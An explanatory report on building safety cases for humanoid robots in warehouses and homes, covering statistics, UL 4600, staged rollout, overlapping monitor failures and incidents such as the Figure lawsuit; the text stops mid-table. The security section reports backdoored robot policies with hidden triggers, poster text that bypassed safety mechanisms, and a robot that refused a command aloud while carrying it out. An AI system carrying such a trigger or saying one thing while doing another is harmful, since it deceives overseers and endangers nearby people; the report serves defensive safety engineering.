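Suppose the maker wants to put ten robots among trained staff for six months, with a supervisor watching. Its main claim could be: "Ten robots on software release 1.4, carrying closed totes in two halls, will seriously injure people less than once per million hours." The claim includes the release, the load and the halls because changing any of them could make it false. Together, the ten robots work 36,400 hours in six months, so a rate of one serious injury per million hours would mean about a 1 in 28 chance of a serious injury in that time.

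Before release, the maker can't prove this rate from operating hours, since that would take three million hours without an injury. It can instead divide the main claim into smaller ones and give each a share of the permitted rate. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches anyone standing or walking | Scanner stop at PL d; the longest measured stop, including stops in mid-stride | Nobody runs | A heavy tote may slide forward |
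| It also stops for people the scanner misses | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss, on 60 robots | The scanner misses at most one approach in 10,000 | Postures that nobody staged |
| No fall hits anyone | The robot stops 3.83 m away; 2,000 test stops without a fall | People stay out of reach of a standing robot | How often the balance controller fails |
| It handles only closed totes | Task list enforced outside the policy; 299 requests for tools, all refused | Staff close the lids | Overfilled totes |
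| Every robot matches the tested ones | End-of-line tests; daily camera check | The factory's reference board is in place | Wear after the first few months |

The five claims in the table support the main claim because the hazard analysis found no other way for the robot to seriously injure someone. If the analysis missed one, the main claim could be false even if all five are true.

The third claim is the weakest. After 2,000 stops with no falls, we can say with 95% confidence only that up to 0.15% of stops could end in a fall. At three stops an hour each, the ten robots will make about 109,000 stops in six months, so there could be as many as 164 falls, or nearly one a day. Safety then depends on people keeping their distance, which they can't do in an aisle 2 m wide.

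The same evidence is good enough for work behind a fence, where a fall damages only totes. The robots can also make practice stops there. At three an hour each, ten robots make 600 a day and 30,000 in 50 days. If none ends in a fall, the upper limit on the chance of a fall per stop drops to one in 10,000, or at most about 11 falls in six months of shared work. It would therefore be sensible to release the robots into a fenced hall and reconsider the shared space after 50 days, with the narrow aisles closed to people whenever a robot is inside.

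### What UL 4600 and the BIG argument add

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as built around a safety case and not tied to any technology. According to The Robot Report, it sets no pass/fail safety criteria, so the maker of the warehouse robot would still have to choose and defend its limit of one injury per million hours. The standard is more useful as a checklist, which includes bought-in components, the handoff from design to manufacturing, maintenance and disposal. Maintenance is a gap in the table above, which doesn't specify who inspects the shoulder brakes after a year.

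The standard also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation to check whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, defines an indicator as a measured value, a threshold, and a claim that becomes false when the value crosses the threshold. Totes per hour is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

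For example, the second claim assumes that the scanner misses at most one approach in 10,000. The maker can check this by counting the people whom the learned detector found and the scanner missed. Ten robots with 10 approaches an hour each have 14,000 approaches a week, so a scanner exactly at the limit misses 1.4 a week on average. If the maker sets the threshold at six misses a week, such a scanner will reach it by chance about once in six years. A scanner five times worse will reach it in 70% of weeks.

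*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) widens the safety case in another way. It puts an ethical argument at the top, a system safety argument below it, and arguments about the AI models at the bottom. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the method comes from the University of York group behind AMLAS.

The ethical argument has to show that no group bears the risk without benefiting. In the warehouse, a cleaner from an outside agency may walk past the robots every evening and gain nothing from faster tote handling. The maker could reduce the cleaner's risk by having the robots sit down during cleaning hours.

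The system argument has to cover the robot outside its operating domain as well as inside it. The table has no claim about a burst pipe or a visitor who wanders in from the loading dock, so it needs a sixth claim, that the robot detects such conditions and switches to its fallback. Habli and colleagues distinguish models trained for one purpose, such as the person detector, from general-purpose models, such as the one on which a developer built the policy. AMLAS covers the detector. Evidence for the general-purpose model comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming.

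Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. They also cite the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

### How an independent reviewer should attack the case

Review by someone looking for flaws is probably the best way to keep a safety case from becoming a paperwork exercise, but UL 4600 doesn't guarantee such a review. Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance. The maker doesn't have to publish the case either. A buyer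 can therefore use a conformity report to judge how far the maker followed the standard, but not to determine whether the robot stops in time.

For a 130 kg biped, the reviewer should also attack the substance, and should be someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. Some useful attacks on the case above would be:

- Look for a way to make a claim false while its evidence stays true. The robot may stop at the right distance every time while an overfilled tote slides out of its grip towards a worker.
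- Compare what the maker tested with what it will ship. If half the 3,000 approaches used release 1.3, they don't automatically count for 1.4.
- Go to the warehouse and check the assumptions. A reviewer who finds 12 open lids among 200 totes on the night shift has falsified the fourth claim's assumption in an hour.
- Ask for every attempt at each test, and for the names of the people who took part. Five actors who kneel the same way 600 times each are not 3,000 different cases.
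- Ask the team what measurement would make it withdraw each claim. If nobody can answer, the claim has no safety performance indicator.

The safety case should include the reviewer's objections next to the maker's replies, including any objections the two could not resolve. Otherwise the person who signs the release will read only the maker's side.

### Six stages from a fence to the public

Each stage below needs its own release decision. The thresholds are invented, and a maker would have to derive its own from its risk assessment.

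| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Supervision | Safety performance indicators | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced work | Assessed stop functions; 2,000 test stops | Supervisor outside the fence; opening the gate stops the robots | Falls per 10,000 stops | A robot keeps moving after the gate opens |
| Supervised shared space | 30,000 fenced stops without a fall; 3,000 staged approaches | One person per hall who only watches and can stop any robot | Scanner misses per week; people within reach of a fall per shift | Six scanner misses in a week, or any injury |
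| Unsupervised shared space | 30,000 shared hours; replays show that no intervention prevented a serious injury | A trained person who can arrive within two minutes | Near misses per 1,000 hours; new kinds of encounter per week | Near misses double, or any injury |
| New task, such as kits | New hazard analysis; repeated tests of every requirement affected | Full supervision for the new task | Early gripper openings per 1,000 handovers | 10 or more early openings; the robot returns to totes |
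| New site | Survey of light, floors, routes and places where staff kneel; two weeks behind a fence | Full supervision for the first month | Approaches per hour; light at floor level | Approaches exceed 15 an hour |
| Public place | New safety case that covers children and untrained adults | A member of staff beside each robot | Times that people touch, block or climb on the robot | Any contact with a child that the robot caused |

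Returning to an earlier stage has to be easy, or staff won't do it when they are busy. The site should keep its fence panels in case they are needed again, and the maker should set the conditions for a return before the stage begins. A site manager should be able to order a return alone. Moving to the next stage should require agreement from both the maker and the reviewer.

A customer doesn't have to reach the last row. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, draws on automated driving to argue that a maker needs more evidence for each increase in automation, and that a less automated product in a narrower role is sometimes more practical. For example, a warehouse operator may want only ten supervised robots that move totes reliably.

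### What a larger fleet changes

Suppose the robots cause exactly one harmful event per million hours and work 20 hours a day.

| Robots | Hours a year | Expected harmful events a year | Time to reach three million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73,000 | 0.073 | 41 years |
| 500 | 3.65 million | 3.65 | 300 days |

The larger fleet takes 300 days to gather the three million hours needed to support the claimed rate. If the robots caused harm at that rate, there would be three harmful events on average in those hours, and only a 5% chance of none. The maker would be measuring the rate by counting injured people. If the robots were ten times safer than the claimed rate, the chance of no harmful events would be 74%.

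A limit per hour also doesn't show how injuries to staff increase as the fleet grows. To keep the total for 500 robots at 0.073 events a year, the maker would have to make each one 50 times safer. If it keeps the old limit instead, it is accepting three or four injuries a year, and the staff should know that figure.

A maker can limit the harm risked in each stage by tying the stage's length to the hours already completed. After T hours without a harmful event, the maker can rule out rates above 3/T with 95% confidence. If it accepts at most one expected event in the next stage at that rate, the stage can last T/3 hours. For example, 300,000 hours without a harmful event would justify another 100,000, and about eight such stages would multiply the total by ten. A maker that considers one expected injury too many can use T/30. The first stage needs a fence because T is zero at the start, so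 the rule can't be used to set that stage's length.

Fleet size also affects how to interpret a single injury. At the permitted rate, ten robots would have only a 7% chance of causing an injury in their first year, so one injury is a good reason to doubt the safety case. With 500 robots, Koopman advises looking across the fleet's history to see whether an injury is one the maker had allowed for or part of a trend. The maker should investigate every injury, whatever the fleet size.

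### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the maker adds 40 robots, introduces kits, opens a second site and withdraws the supervisor, all in one month, and near misses rise from 20 to 60 per 1,000 hours. Any of the four changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible. That leaves 15 possible explanations, so the only safe response is to undo all four changes.

The earlier evidence is also less useful after such a month, because 30,000 hours of carrying totes in one warehouse show very little about how a robot will handle kits in a new building with nobody watching.

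Making four changes one after another, at six months each, takes two years, while a competitor might make them all at once. The maker can save time by running some changes in parallel on different robots. Ten robots could assemble kits at the old site under supervision while ten others carry totes at the new site. Each group then differs from the original robots in one main respect, and the original robots serve as a comparison. Only kit assembly at the new site, which combines both changes, has to wait for the results from the two groups.

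### Agility's record

Agility Robotics has the best-documented record for a humanoid at work. The company's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* reports more than 65,000 hours for Digit 4 over nearly three years, about what three robots would accumulate by working 20 hours a day. Digit worked behind barriers throughout that period.

In November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit had passed a field inspection recognised by the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, at a customer's fulfilment site. This is good evidence for the fenced stage, at least for that installation.

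The hours support a much weaker conclusion. Even with no relevant harmful event, they would rule out only rates above about 4.6 per 100,000 hours, 46 times the limit in the warehouse example. Agility's September announcement gives the number of hours and totes and an accuracy of about 98%, but not the number of falls, protective stops or injuries. Because people are rarely near a fenced robot, its hours include almost none of the encounters that matter in a shared aisle.

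The same accuracy also carries more risk without a fence. If the illustrative robot moved 800 totes a day and got 2% wrong, it would make 16 mistakes a day. Behind a fence, those mistakes would waste time, but near people, a few might be dropped totes that could injure someone.

Agility's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents. To make this a safety performance indicator, the company would have to define an incident, set a threshold and name the claim that depends on it.

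Early access to Digit 5 should begin in the first half of 2027, with general availability by the end of that year. Agility plans to give it new legs, new actuators and interchangeable grippers, add tasks such as kitting and machine tending, sell it in Europe, and have it work without barriers, so much of Digit 4's record will not carry over.

The fleet may also grow quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis of Agility's filing, counts three robots at the flagship customer and an order from one related party for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027. At 20 hours a day, 1,000 robots would match Digit 4's entire record of operating hours in just over three days. Under the T/3 rule, 65,000 clean hours would justify about 21,700 more, which those robots would use up in a little over a day. Agility's orders depend on contractual milestones, so the fleet could grow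 much more slowly.

Some of Agility's plans are more gradual. The company announced in October that GXO, a logistics company, will start at two new sites in early 2027 with Digit 4 and move to Digit 5 when it becomes available (Agility Robotics, 2026), so the site will change first and the robot later. Agility's chairman, Shelton (2026), told a US Senate subcommittee that starting in controlled environments is the fastest and most responsible path, and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". For Digit 5, that data should include falls per 1,000 hours and the longest stopping distance, reported separately for work in fenced areas and work in spaces shared with people.

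### A robot for the home, and what cars have taught

1X is taking a shorter route with its home robot, NEO. In April 2026, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in California. The first robots would go to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and customer shipments were planned for 2026. Customers had bought the first year's output, over 10,000 robots, in five days. In November 2026, Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* still said that the first owners would receive a robot that does only basic tasks by itself. 1X blocks cooking altogether. For unfamiliar tasks, an employee with a virtual-reality headset will guide the robot remotely, at a time the owner has booked. Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter.

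1X restricts NEO's tasks and autonomy, and has also reduced the physical hazard. NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, and its fall would release less than a quarter of the energy of the 130 kg robot's. But expanding to 10,000 homes adds 10,000 different buildings at once, with no safety engineer to survey them. If each robot worked three hours a day, the fleet would reach three million hours in 100 days, and a rate of one harmful event per million hours would mean about 11 events a year. Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* points to children, pets and wet floors as difficulties for home robots, and reports that Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, thinks humanoids in households are more than ten years away. He is not a neutral judge, because his company sells a much heavier robot to factories, but nobody has yet published evidence that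 would prove him wrong about children.

Automated driving companies have had more time to try expanding in stages. Waymo carried passengers without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix before it did so in San Francisco, and by 2023 Kusano and colleagues could compare 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. That was enough to compare rates of common crashes, but it showed little about deaths, which occur roughly once per 80 million miles in American traffic. A robot maker with 65,000 hours has far less evidence, and it probably has no good figure for how often one warehouse worker carrying totes injures another.

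Tests of self-driving cars have also shown that a human supervisor may add little safety. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Someone who watches ten robots for a month without seeing a fault will get bored too. The maker can stage a mock failure once a week and measure how long the supervisor takes to press the stop button.

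### Near misses, remote help and fleet-wide stops

Near misses are useful because they happen often enough to count. At a rate of 20 per 1,000 hours, ten robots each running 140 hours a week have 28 near misses a week, and a doubling to 56 would be obvious within days. If the rate of serious injuries doubled from one to two per million hours, the same ten robots would probably take years to cause one.

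The robots can log some near misses automatically, such as when a person is close enough to be hit if a moving robot falls. Staff have to report the others, such as when a worker jumps back. If a manager blames people for standing in the wrong place, staff will report fewer near misses even though the danger is the same. The site should therefore compare staff reports with the automatic log and treat it as a warning if reports suddenly stop.

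A remote operator can free a stuck robot without sending anyone, but has a narrow view and a delayed connection. If the signal takes half a second each way, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 m before even an instant reaction can reach it. The protective stop, the task list and the speed limits should therefore still apply when an operator is in control. The maker should also count remotely controlled hours separately, because they don't show how the policy behaves. NEO's ear rings change colour when an employee is in control, so people in the room can at least see who is making the decisions.

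Attackers can also exploit a robot's remote connection. Shelton's testimony mentions a vulnerability that allowed remote takeover of a Chinese humanoid. No external message should be able to disable a robot's built-in stop function.

If a release turns out to be dangerous, the maker has to stop every robot that runs it. If one robot in 1,000 falls when stopped instantly, stopping 500 at once will cause an average of one fall for every two such shutdowns, and some robots will end up blocking fire exits. Unless the danger is immediate, it is better to have each robot put down its load, move clear of doors and sit.

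The fleet-wide command can't replace local protection, because a warehouse may lose its connection. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Hurst says that Digit 5 makes its safety decisions on board and its safety controller can intervene without the cloud. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a handheld pendant that lets a person stop a robot. For the warehouse, anyone should be able to stop a robot, the site manager should be able to stop a whole site, and the maker should be able to stop the fleet. Restarting should require a named person and a written reason.

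### After an injury

A robot can make an injury worse by what it does in the seconds after an accident. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over. Cruise suspended its operations that month. UL notes that the third edition of UL 4600, published seven months before the accident, added requirements on behaviour after an incident.

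A biped that has fallen on someone must not try to stand up, because it would push off against the person underneath. It shouldn't stay there either, but two colleagues can't easily lift a 130 kg robot. The site needs a hoist or a release that lets the robot's limbs move freely, and staff who have practised using it.

Meanwhile, the robot should save its exact software release and the last few minutes of images, joint positions, policy outputs and monitor decisions. Nobody should restart or update it until the investigators have copied these records. The investigators should include someone from outside the team that wrote the safety case, since that team has the most to lose if a claim proves false. They must find out which claim failed and which other robots depend on it. If the cause was a bent bracket on one robot, the others can probably keep working after a check. If it was the policy,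 every robot with that release shares the fault and should go back one deployment stage.

### Whether learning justifies exposing the public early

The argument for early exposure is that some lessons can be learned only in the field. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies data for training AI, makes a version of this argument in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). He says robots have to learn from every unexpected situation and failure, and that humanoids are about a decade behind automated vehicles in building the systems for this. Real homes are also more varied than any laboratory. If robots eventually prevent many back injuries, or help people live at home for longer, delaying deployment also harms the people who would have benefited sooner.

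This is a good argument for field work but a weaker one for starting with the public. The maker can learn most of what it needs to know about a new robot, such as how often it falls, by testing it behind a fence. Trials with warehouse staff can supply much of the rest, and those staff have training, a supervisor and, ideally, a say in the decision, none of which a shopper's child has. The maker also learns from exposing the child only if it notices the near miss, records it and changes the robot, which Cass thinks the industry is not yet equipped to do.

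Homes fall somewhere in between. Buyers can accept the risk for themselves but not really for a visiting toddler. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes to improve the robot, although Smartmania reports that sharing is optional. If a household opts out, its guests bear the same risk and the maker learns less from that home. Early home use seems defensible for a light robot with a short task list and adults who have agreed to its use, provided that the robot stays seated when children are in the room. A maker should not use deployment among the public to improve a 130 kg biped while it still can't say how often the robot falls.

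## Where the layers fail together or conflict

A robot's layers of protection can compensate for an unknown fall rate only if they rarely fail for the same reason and don't interfere with each other. A maker that can't say how often its biped falls may argue that a serious injury would require several failures at once, because the task list excludes handling blades, monitors reject bad plans, and the protective stop keeps people at a distance.

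### How shared misses change the calculation

Suppose two monitors each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. Now suppose the second monitor also misses 5% of the hazards that the first one misses. The joint rate is then

`0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005`, or one in 20,000,

which is 50 times higher. The warehouse robot comes close to people about 200 times a day. If each of these approaches is a hazard, both monitors would miss one every 14 years in the independent case, but every 100 days with the overlap.

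| Design | Hazards that every monitor misses |
|---|---|
| Two monitors, independent misses | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two monitors, 5% of misses shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same, plus a third monitor with the same blind spot | Still about 1 in 20,000 |
| Two monitors that are each ten times better, 5% shared | 1 in 200,000 |
| The original two monitors, 0.5% shared | 1 in 200,000 |

Reducing the overlap tenfold helps as much as making both monitors ten times better, and it may be much cheaper.

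A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several protections. The beta factor is the share of failures that are of this kind. For electronics, the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 is based on a beta factor of 2%, provided the design includes enough precautions, such as separate wiring. There is no accepted figure for failures shared by two neural networks.

Using separate development teams does not guarantee independent errors either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The individual versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

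The maker can measure the overlap between the two monitors' misses as it would for a camera and a scanner, by testing one monitor on hazards that the other missed. If it catches all 59 hazards in such a test, the maker can be 95% confident that the overlap is below 5%. Ten robots would take about a month to produce 59 misses for the test. But neither log records a hazard that both monitors missed, so the maker needs another source, such as ceiling cameras or people who review random recordings. This is the best check available, although a pallet that hides a worker from the robot may also hide the worker from the ceiling camera.

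### Where shared failures come from

| Shared cause | How two layers fail together | Best remedy | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | A tote blocks the view that both the person detector and the semantic monitor use | A different kind of sensor in another place | One pallet can block both |
| Training data | Neither network has learned from people in rain ponchos | Different people collect each data set at different sites | Rare cases are rare at every site |
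| Base model | The planner and its monitor both take solvent for water | A different model, or a rule that needs no recognition | Suppliers train on much the same internet material |
| Power supply | One failed converter shuts down the main computer and the safety controller | A separate supply for the stop | The robot still needs motor power to stay upright |
| Mistaken requirement | Both teams test only upright people, as the specification tells them to | An outsider derives the requirement again from the hazard analysis | The outsider may not think of kneeling either |

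The mistaken requirement is probably the hardest to find, because every test passes.

Errors also pass from one layer to the next. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to red-team robots, point out that a weakness in perception or planning can cause unsafe behaviour in every later layer. They add that checking the physical world requires a machine-readable description of it, which usually comes from another AI system.

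Adding touch sensing could reduce this dependence. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), the Italian company's Gene.01 humanoid has a skin that detects proximity, force and contact, along with independent safety-critical controls. Such a skin could detect a worker the cameras cannot see, but probably only at close range, when a walking robot has little room to brake. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027.

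Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, writing in Machine Design, calls for safety to become a networked utility. A site-wide controller would authorise each robot's movements according to how crowded a zone is, and could slow a robot before a worker comes within range of its scanner. Robots would also warn people through wearable devices milliseconds before losing balance, but nobody can step aside that quickly. If every robot relies on one controller, the controller's failure affects them all. The network should therefore only add restrictions, and a robot that loses its connection should switch to the strictest ones, although a network fault would then slow the whole warehouse.

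### Three conflicts on the warehouse robot

Layers can also cause harm even when each one works. Suppose the robot is lifting a 15 kg tote to chest height, 1.3 m above the floor, when a worker kneels beside it. The safety controller triggers a stop. If the gripper opens when it loses power, so that a trapped hand can escape, the tote falls. A fall from that height releases about 190 J, more than the robot's own kinetic energy at top walking speed. A gripper that stays closed would prevent the fall but could keep a hand trapped.

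The best compromise is probably a gripper that stays closed without power and has a manual release. During a stop, the robot should lower the tote if it has time. Reacting takes 0.2 s and lowering the tote by 1 m at 0.5 m/s takes 2 s, and a walking person covers 3.5 m in those 2.2 s. The robot therefore has just enough time if the person enters at the edge of the 3.83 m protective zone. If a worker steps out from behind a pallet 2 m away, the robot should hold the tote still instead. Even with this gripper, someone with one hand trapped may be unable to reach the release, and the tote will still drop if the robot falls.

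In the second conflict, the robot stands with its back to a shelf, beside a lane reserved for people. A worker pushes a loaded pallet truck towards it while looking at a phone. At 1.5 m, the speed filter described earlier requires the robot to move away at 1.1 m/s. The only free space is the lane, which the semantic monitor forbids the robot to enter. No movement satisfies both, so the robot will probably fall back on standing still, and the truck may knock the 130 kg robot onto the worker.

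To prevent this, the maker can separate absolute bans from precautions. Staying out of an empty lane is a precaution, so the robot may enter it to avoid a collision if a fast sensor confirms that the lane is empty. The rule may be out of date, since a semantic monitor like CORE takes about 4 s to produce its rules. The maker can label known rules as bans or precautions in advance, but a rule that a model writes on the spot for an unfamiliar scene has no such label.

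The third conflict concerns time. A planner picks an empty spot on a shelf from a camera image. Computing the plan takes 0.5 s, and the arm takes another 1.5 s to bring the tote there. Meanwhile, a worker puts a hand on the spot. The tote comes down on the hand, even though the plan was correct for the image and the controller reached exactly the position it received.

Every plan should therefore record when its image was taken and when the plan expires. A rough limit on the image's age is the spare distance divided by the closing speed. If the hand starts 0.5 m away and moves at 1.6 m/s, the image is usable for about 0.3 s. A language model that needs a second to answer can't meet that limit, so it should choose only the shelf, and a faster component should check the spot just before the tote touches it. Checking whether a plan has expired requires synchronised clocks. Two computer clocks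 whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by more than 4 s a day. If one time service corrects all the clocks, it becomes another shared cause of failure.

A robot's words and movements can also conflict. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes research in which a robot sometimes refused a dangerous command aloud while its motion controller carried it out. A refusal must therefore cancel the motion command, and testers should check whether the robot stays still.

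### A rule for priority and where it breaks down

When layers disagree, the one that guards against the most severe and immediate harm should decide first. The others then choose among the movements that remain. For the warehouse robot, the order could be:

1. Stay balanced and keep hold of the load.
2. Avoid hitting people, by stopping or moving away.
3. Obey the semantic monitor.
4. Finish the task.

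If no movement satisfies all four demands, the robot drops the lowest-ranked one first. It therefore steps into the empty lane to avoid the pallet truck, and it keeps its grip on the tote during a protective stop.

The rule works well when every layer only restricts the robot. If three layers set speed limits of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 m/s, the robot walks at 0.25 m/s and satisfies them all. The rule works less well when safety requires a movement. Suppose the arm has pinned a worker's hand against a shelf. The worker needs the arm to back off, but the safety controller has priority and freezes it, because the controller receives distances and no information about the hand. A robot about to fall may also have to take a quick step to recover, and the only place for its foot may be where someone is kneeling.

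The order of severity can also change with the scene. Suppose the pedestrian lane is wet and standing still is certain to bruise the worker. With the weights from the section on testing, a bruise counts 100 and a permanent injury 10,000, so standing still has an expected harm of 100. If stepping onto the wet floor has a 2% chance of causing a fall that permanently injures someone, its expected harm is 200, and the robot should stand still. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected harm is 50, and the robot should step aside. The decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 1%, which no robot can estimate reliably while a truck is approaching.

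It is better to settle such conflicts during design. Six layers make 15 pairs. For each pair, the team can look for a situation in which the two layers require opposite actions, decide which layer takes priority, and test the result. The robot can also check before it enters an aisle that it will have a way out that every layer permits. However, testing pairs does not cover the 20 possible combinations of three layers, and a robot that enters only when it has a way out will spend a lot of time waiting outside busy aisles.

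### Attacks that leave every component working

In the first section's example, a technician set the wrong zero on a wrist force sensor, and the robot pressed too hard. An intruder who changed that stored value would cause the same injury. The sensor would still send readings, the controller would still respond, and the self-test would pass.

According to The Robot Report, attackers can corrupt the training data, the software around the model, or the scene the robot perceives. It describes 2025 research in which a backdoor, or hidden trigger, changed a robot's movements in 97% of attempts without otherwise affecting its performance. In related work, a backdoor survived further training. Alt and colleagues cite trials on real robots in which text on posters and bags bypassed safety mechanisms in varied light and from several angles. VicOne sells protection against such attacks, but the concern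 doesn't depend on its products.

An attack also invalidates the statistics behind the other layers. The figure of one miss in 1,000 applies to hazards that arise by chance, but an attacker can choose a hazard that both monitors miss and present it to 500 robots on the same day. Attackers can also make some robots fall without controlling their motors, by repeatedly forcing the fleet to stop.

Security therefore belongs in the same hazard analysis as worn brakes and kneeling workers. In STPA, analysts considering why a distance reading might be wrong would include dirt, a loose cable and an attacker, all of which can lead to the same collision. A separate security review might rank threats by how much confidential data they expose. It would probably rank tampering with a wrist sensor's zero value near the bottom, because that value is not confidential.

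Analysing safety and security together also reveals conflicts between them. Security engineers may want to disconnect a robot as soon as they suspect an intrusion, while safety engineers want to keep it connected so that they can stop it remotely. Alt and colleagues note that a permanent connection creates security and privacy risks, but that reconfiguring a disconnected fleet may require visits to many warehouses and homes.

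The best remedy is a safety controller that accepts remote requests to stop but no remote changes to its settings, on a robot that installs software releases only after checking the maker's digital signature. These measures limit how much an intruder can interfere with the protective stop. They don't help if the maker unknowingly signs a policy with a hidden trigger, because the stop can't recognise a blade that the robot extends at a permitted speed.

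### Gaps between teams

Organisations can also create shared failures. Suppose the detector team reports each person's position as the middle of the torso, but the team that writes the speed filter treats that position as the nearest point of the body. If a worker stretches out an arm, the hand may be 0.85 m closer to the robot than the torso is. A filter that keeps the robot 1 m from the torso would then keep it only 0.15 m from the hand. Both teams pass their own tests because each uses its own definition. Unless someone is responsible for checking that the definitions match, the error may go unnoticed until the robot comes too close to a worker.

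Schedule pressure can weaken a claim without anyone deciding to. The maker planned 2,995 clean trials, or 150 hours of testing, to support a violation rate below 0.1%. If the hardware arrives late and the launch date stays fixed, the testers may have only 50 hours and complete 1,000 clean trials, which support a limit of 0.3%. If the release document still states 0.1%, the maker has accepted a possible rate three times the one it claims.

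For each hazard, one named person should be responsible for the evidence across every layer and have the authority to block a release. If the test programme is shortened, the operating domain should automatically be narrowed. Both measures depend on managers respecting them, and those managers usually also set the launch date.

### The dispute between Figure and Robert Gruendel

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his central allegation, that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

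In the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots when he joined. He says the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety roadmap but disliked written product requirements. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* also reports his allegation that his weekly safety meetings with Adcock became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly. According to Newsio (2025), the complaint also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan in the month it closed an investment round, although the plan had helped to persuade investors.

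Gruendel says he measured impacts from the Figure 02 robot in July 2025 at twenty times the pain threshold, and estimated them at more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists further allegations from the complaint, including that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, that Figure dropped certification of an emergency stop, and that it removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

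Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), none of the claims had been tried by 6 December 2026.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Gruendel says in his complaint that Figure gave him a raise and a favourable review weeks before dismissing him on 2 September 2025, and that it cited a change in business direction at the time. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with a dismissal for poor performance. But Gruendel had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" on 30 June, in a post about its battery. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that one of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation when an employee is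 dismissed within 90 days of complaining about working conditions. The employer can rebut that presumption.

The more serious allegation against Figure is that the same few executives weakened the written requirements, the emergency stop and the physical safeguard. These are nominally separate layers, but they share a cause of failure if one decision can remove all of them. The measured forces alone would not show that the workplace was unsafe, because a robot strong enough for factory work may well be able to break bones, and a fence can still keep people out of its reach.

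To guard against this, a safety head can report to the board instead of to the engineers who run the launch. A company that weakens a safety plan should give written notice to anyone who relied on it, including investors and customers. Publishing failures would help too. While Gruendel still worked there, Figure announced a safety centre that would issue quarterly reports listing failures, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. A buyer could ask to see those reports. But a board may want an early launch as much as the executives do, and a whistleblower lawsuit can take years to establish what happened.

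### A robot that kicked a child

A video that spread in June 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a kindergarten boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy leaned in close during a martial arts show and the robot's foot hit him during a spinning kick. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. Philenews' *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλωτσάει κατά λάθος μικρό παιδί (βίντεο)*, a Cypriot report on what appears to be the same video, describes dozens of small children near the robot.

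*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If it was, a search for broken parts would find nothing. The table assumes that the kick takes 1 s and reaches 0.8 m, and that a child can approach at 1.6 m/s.

| Layer | Could it have prevented the injury? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
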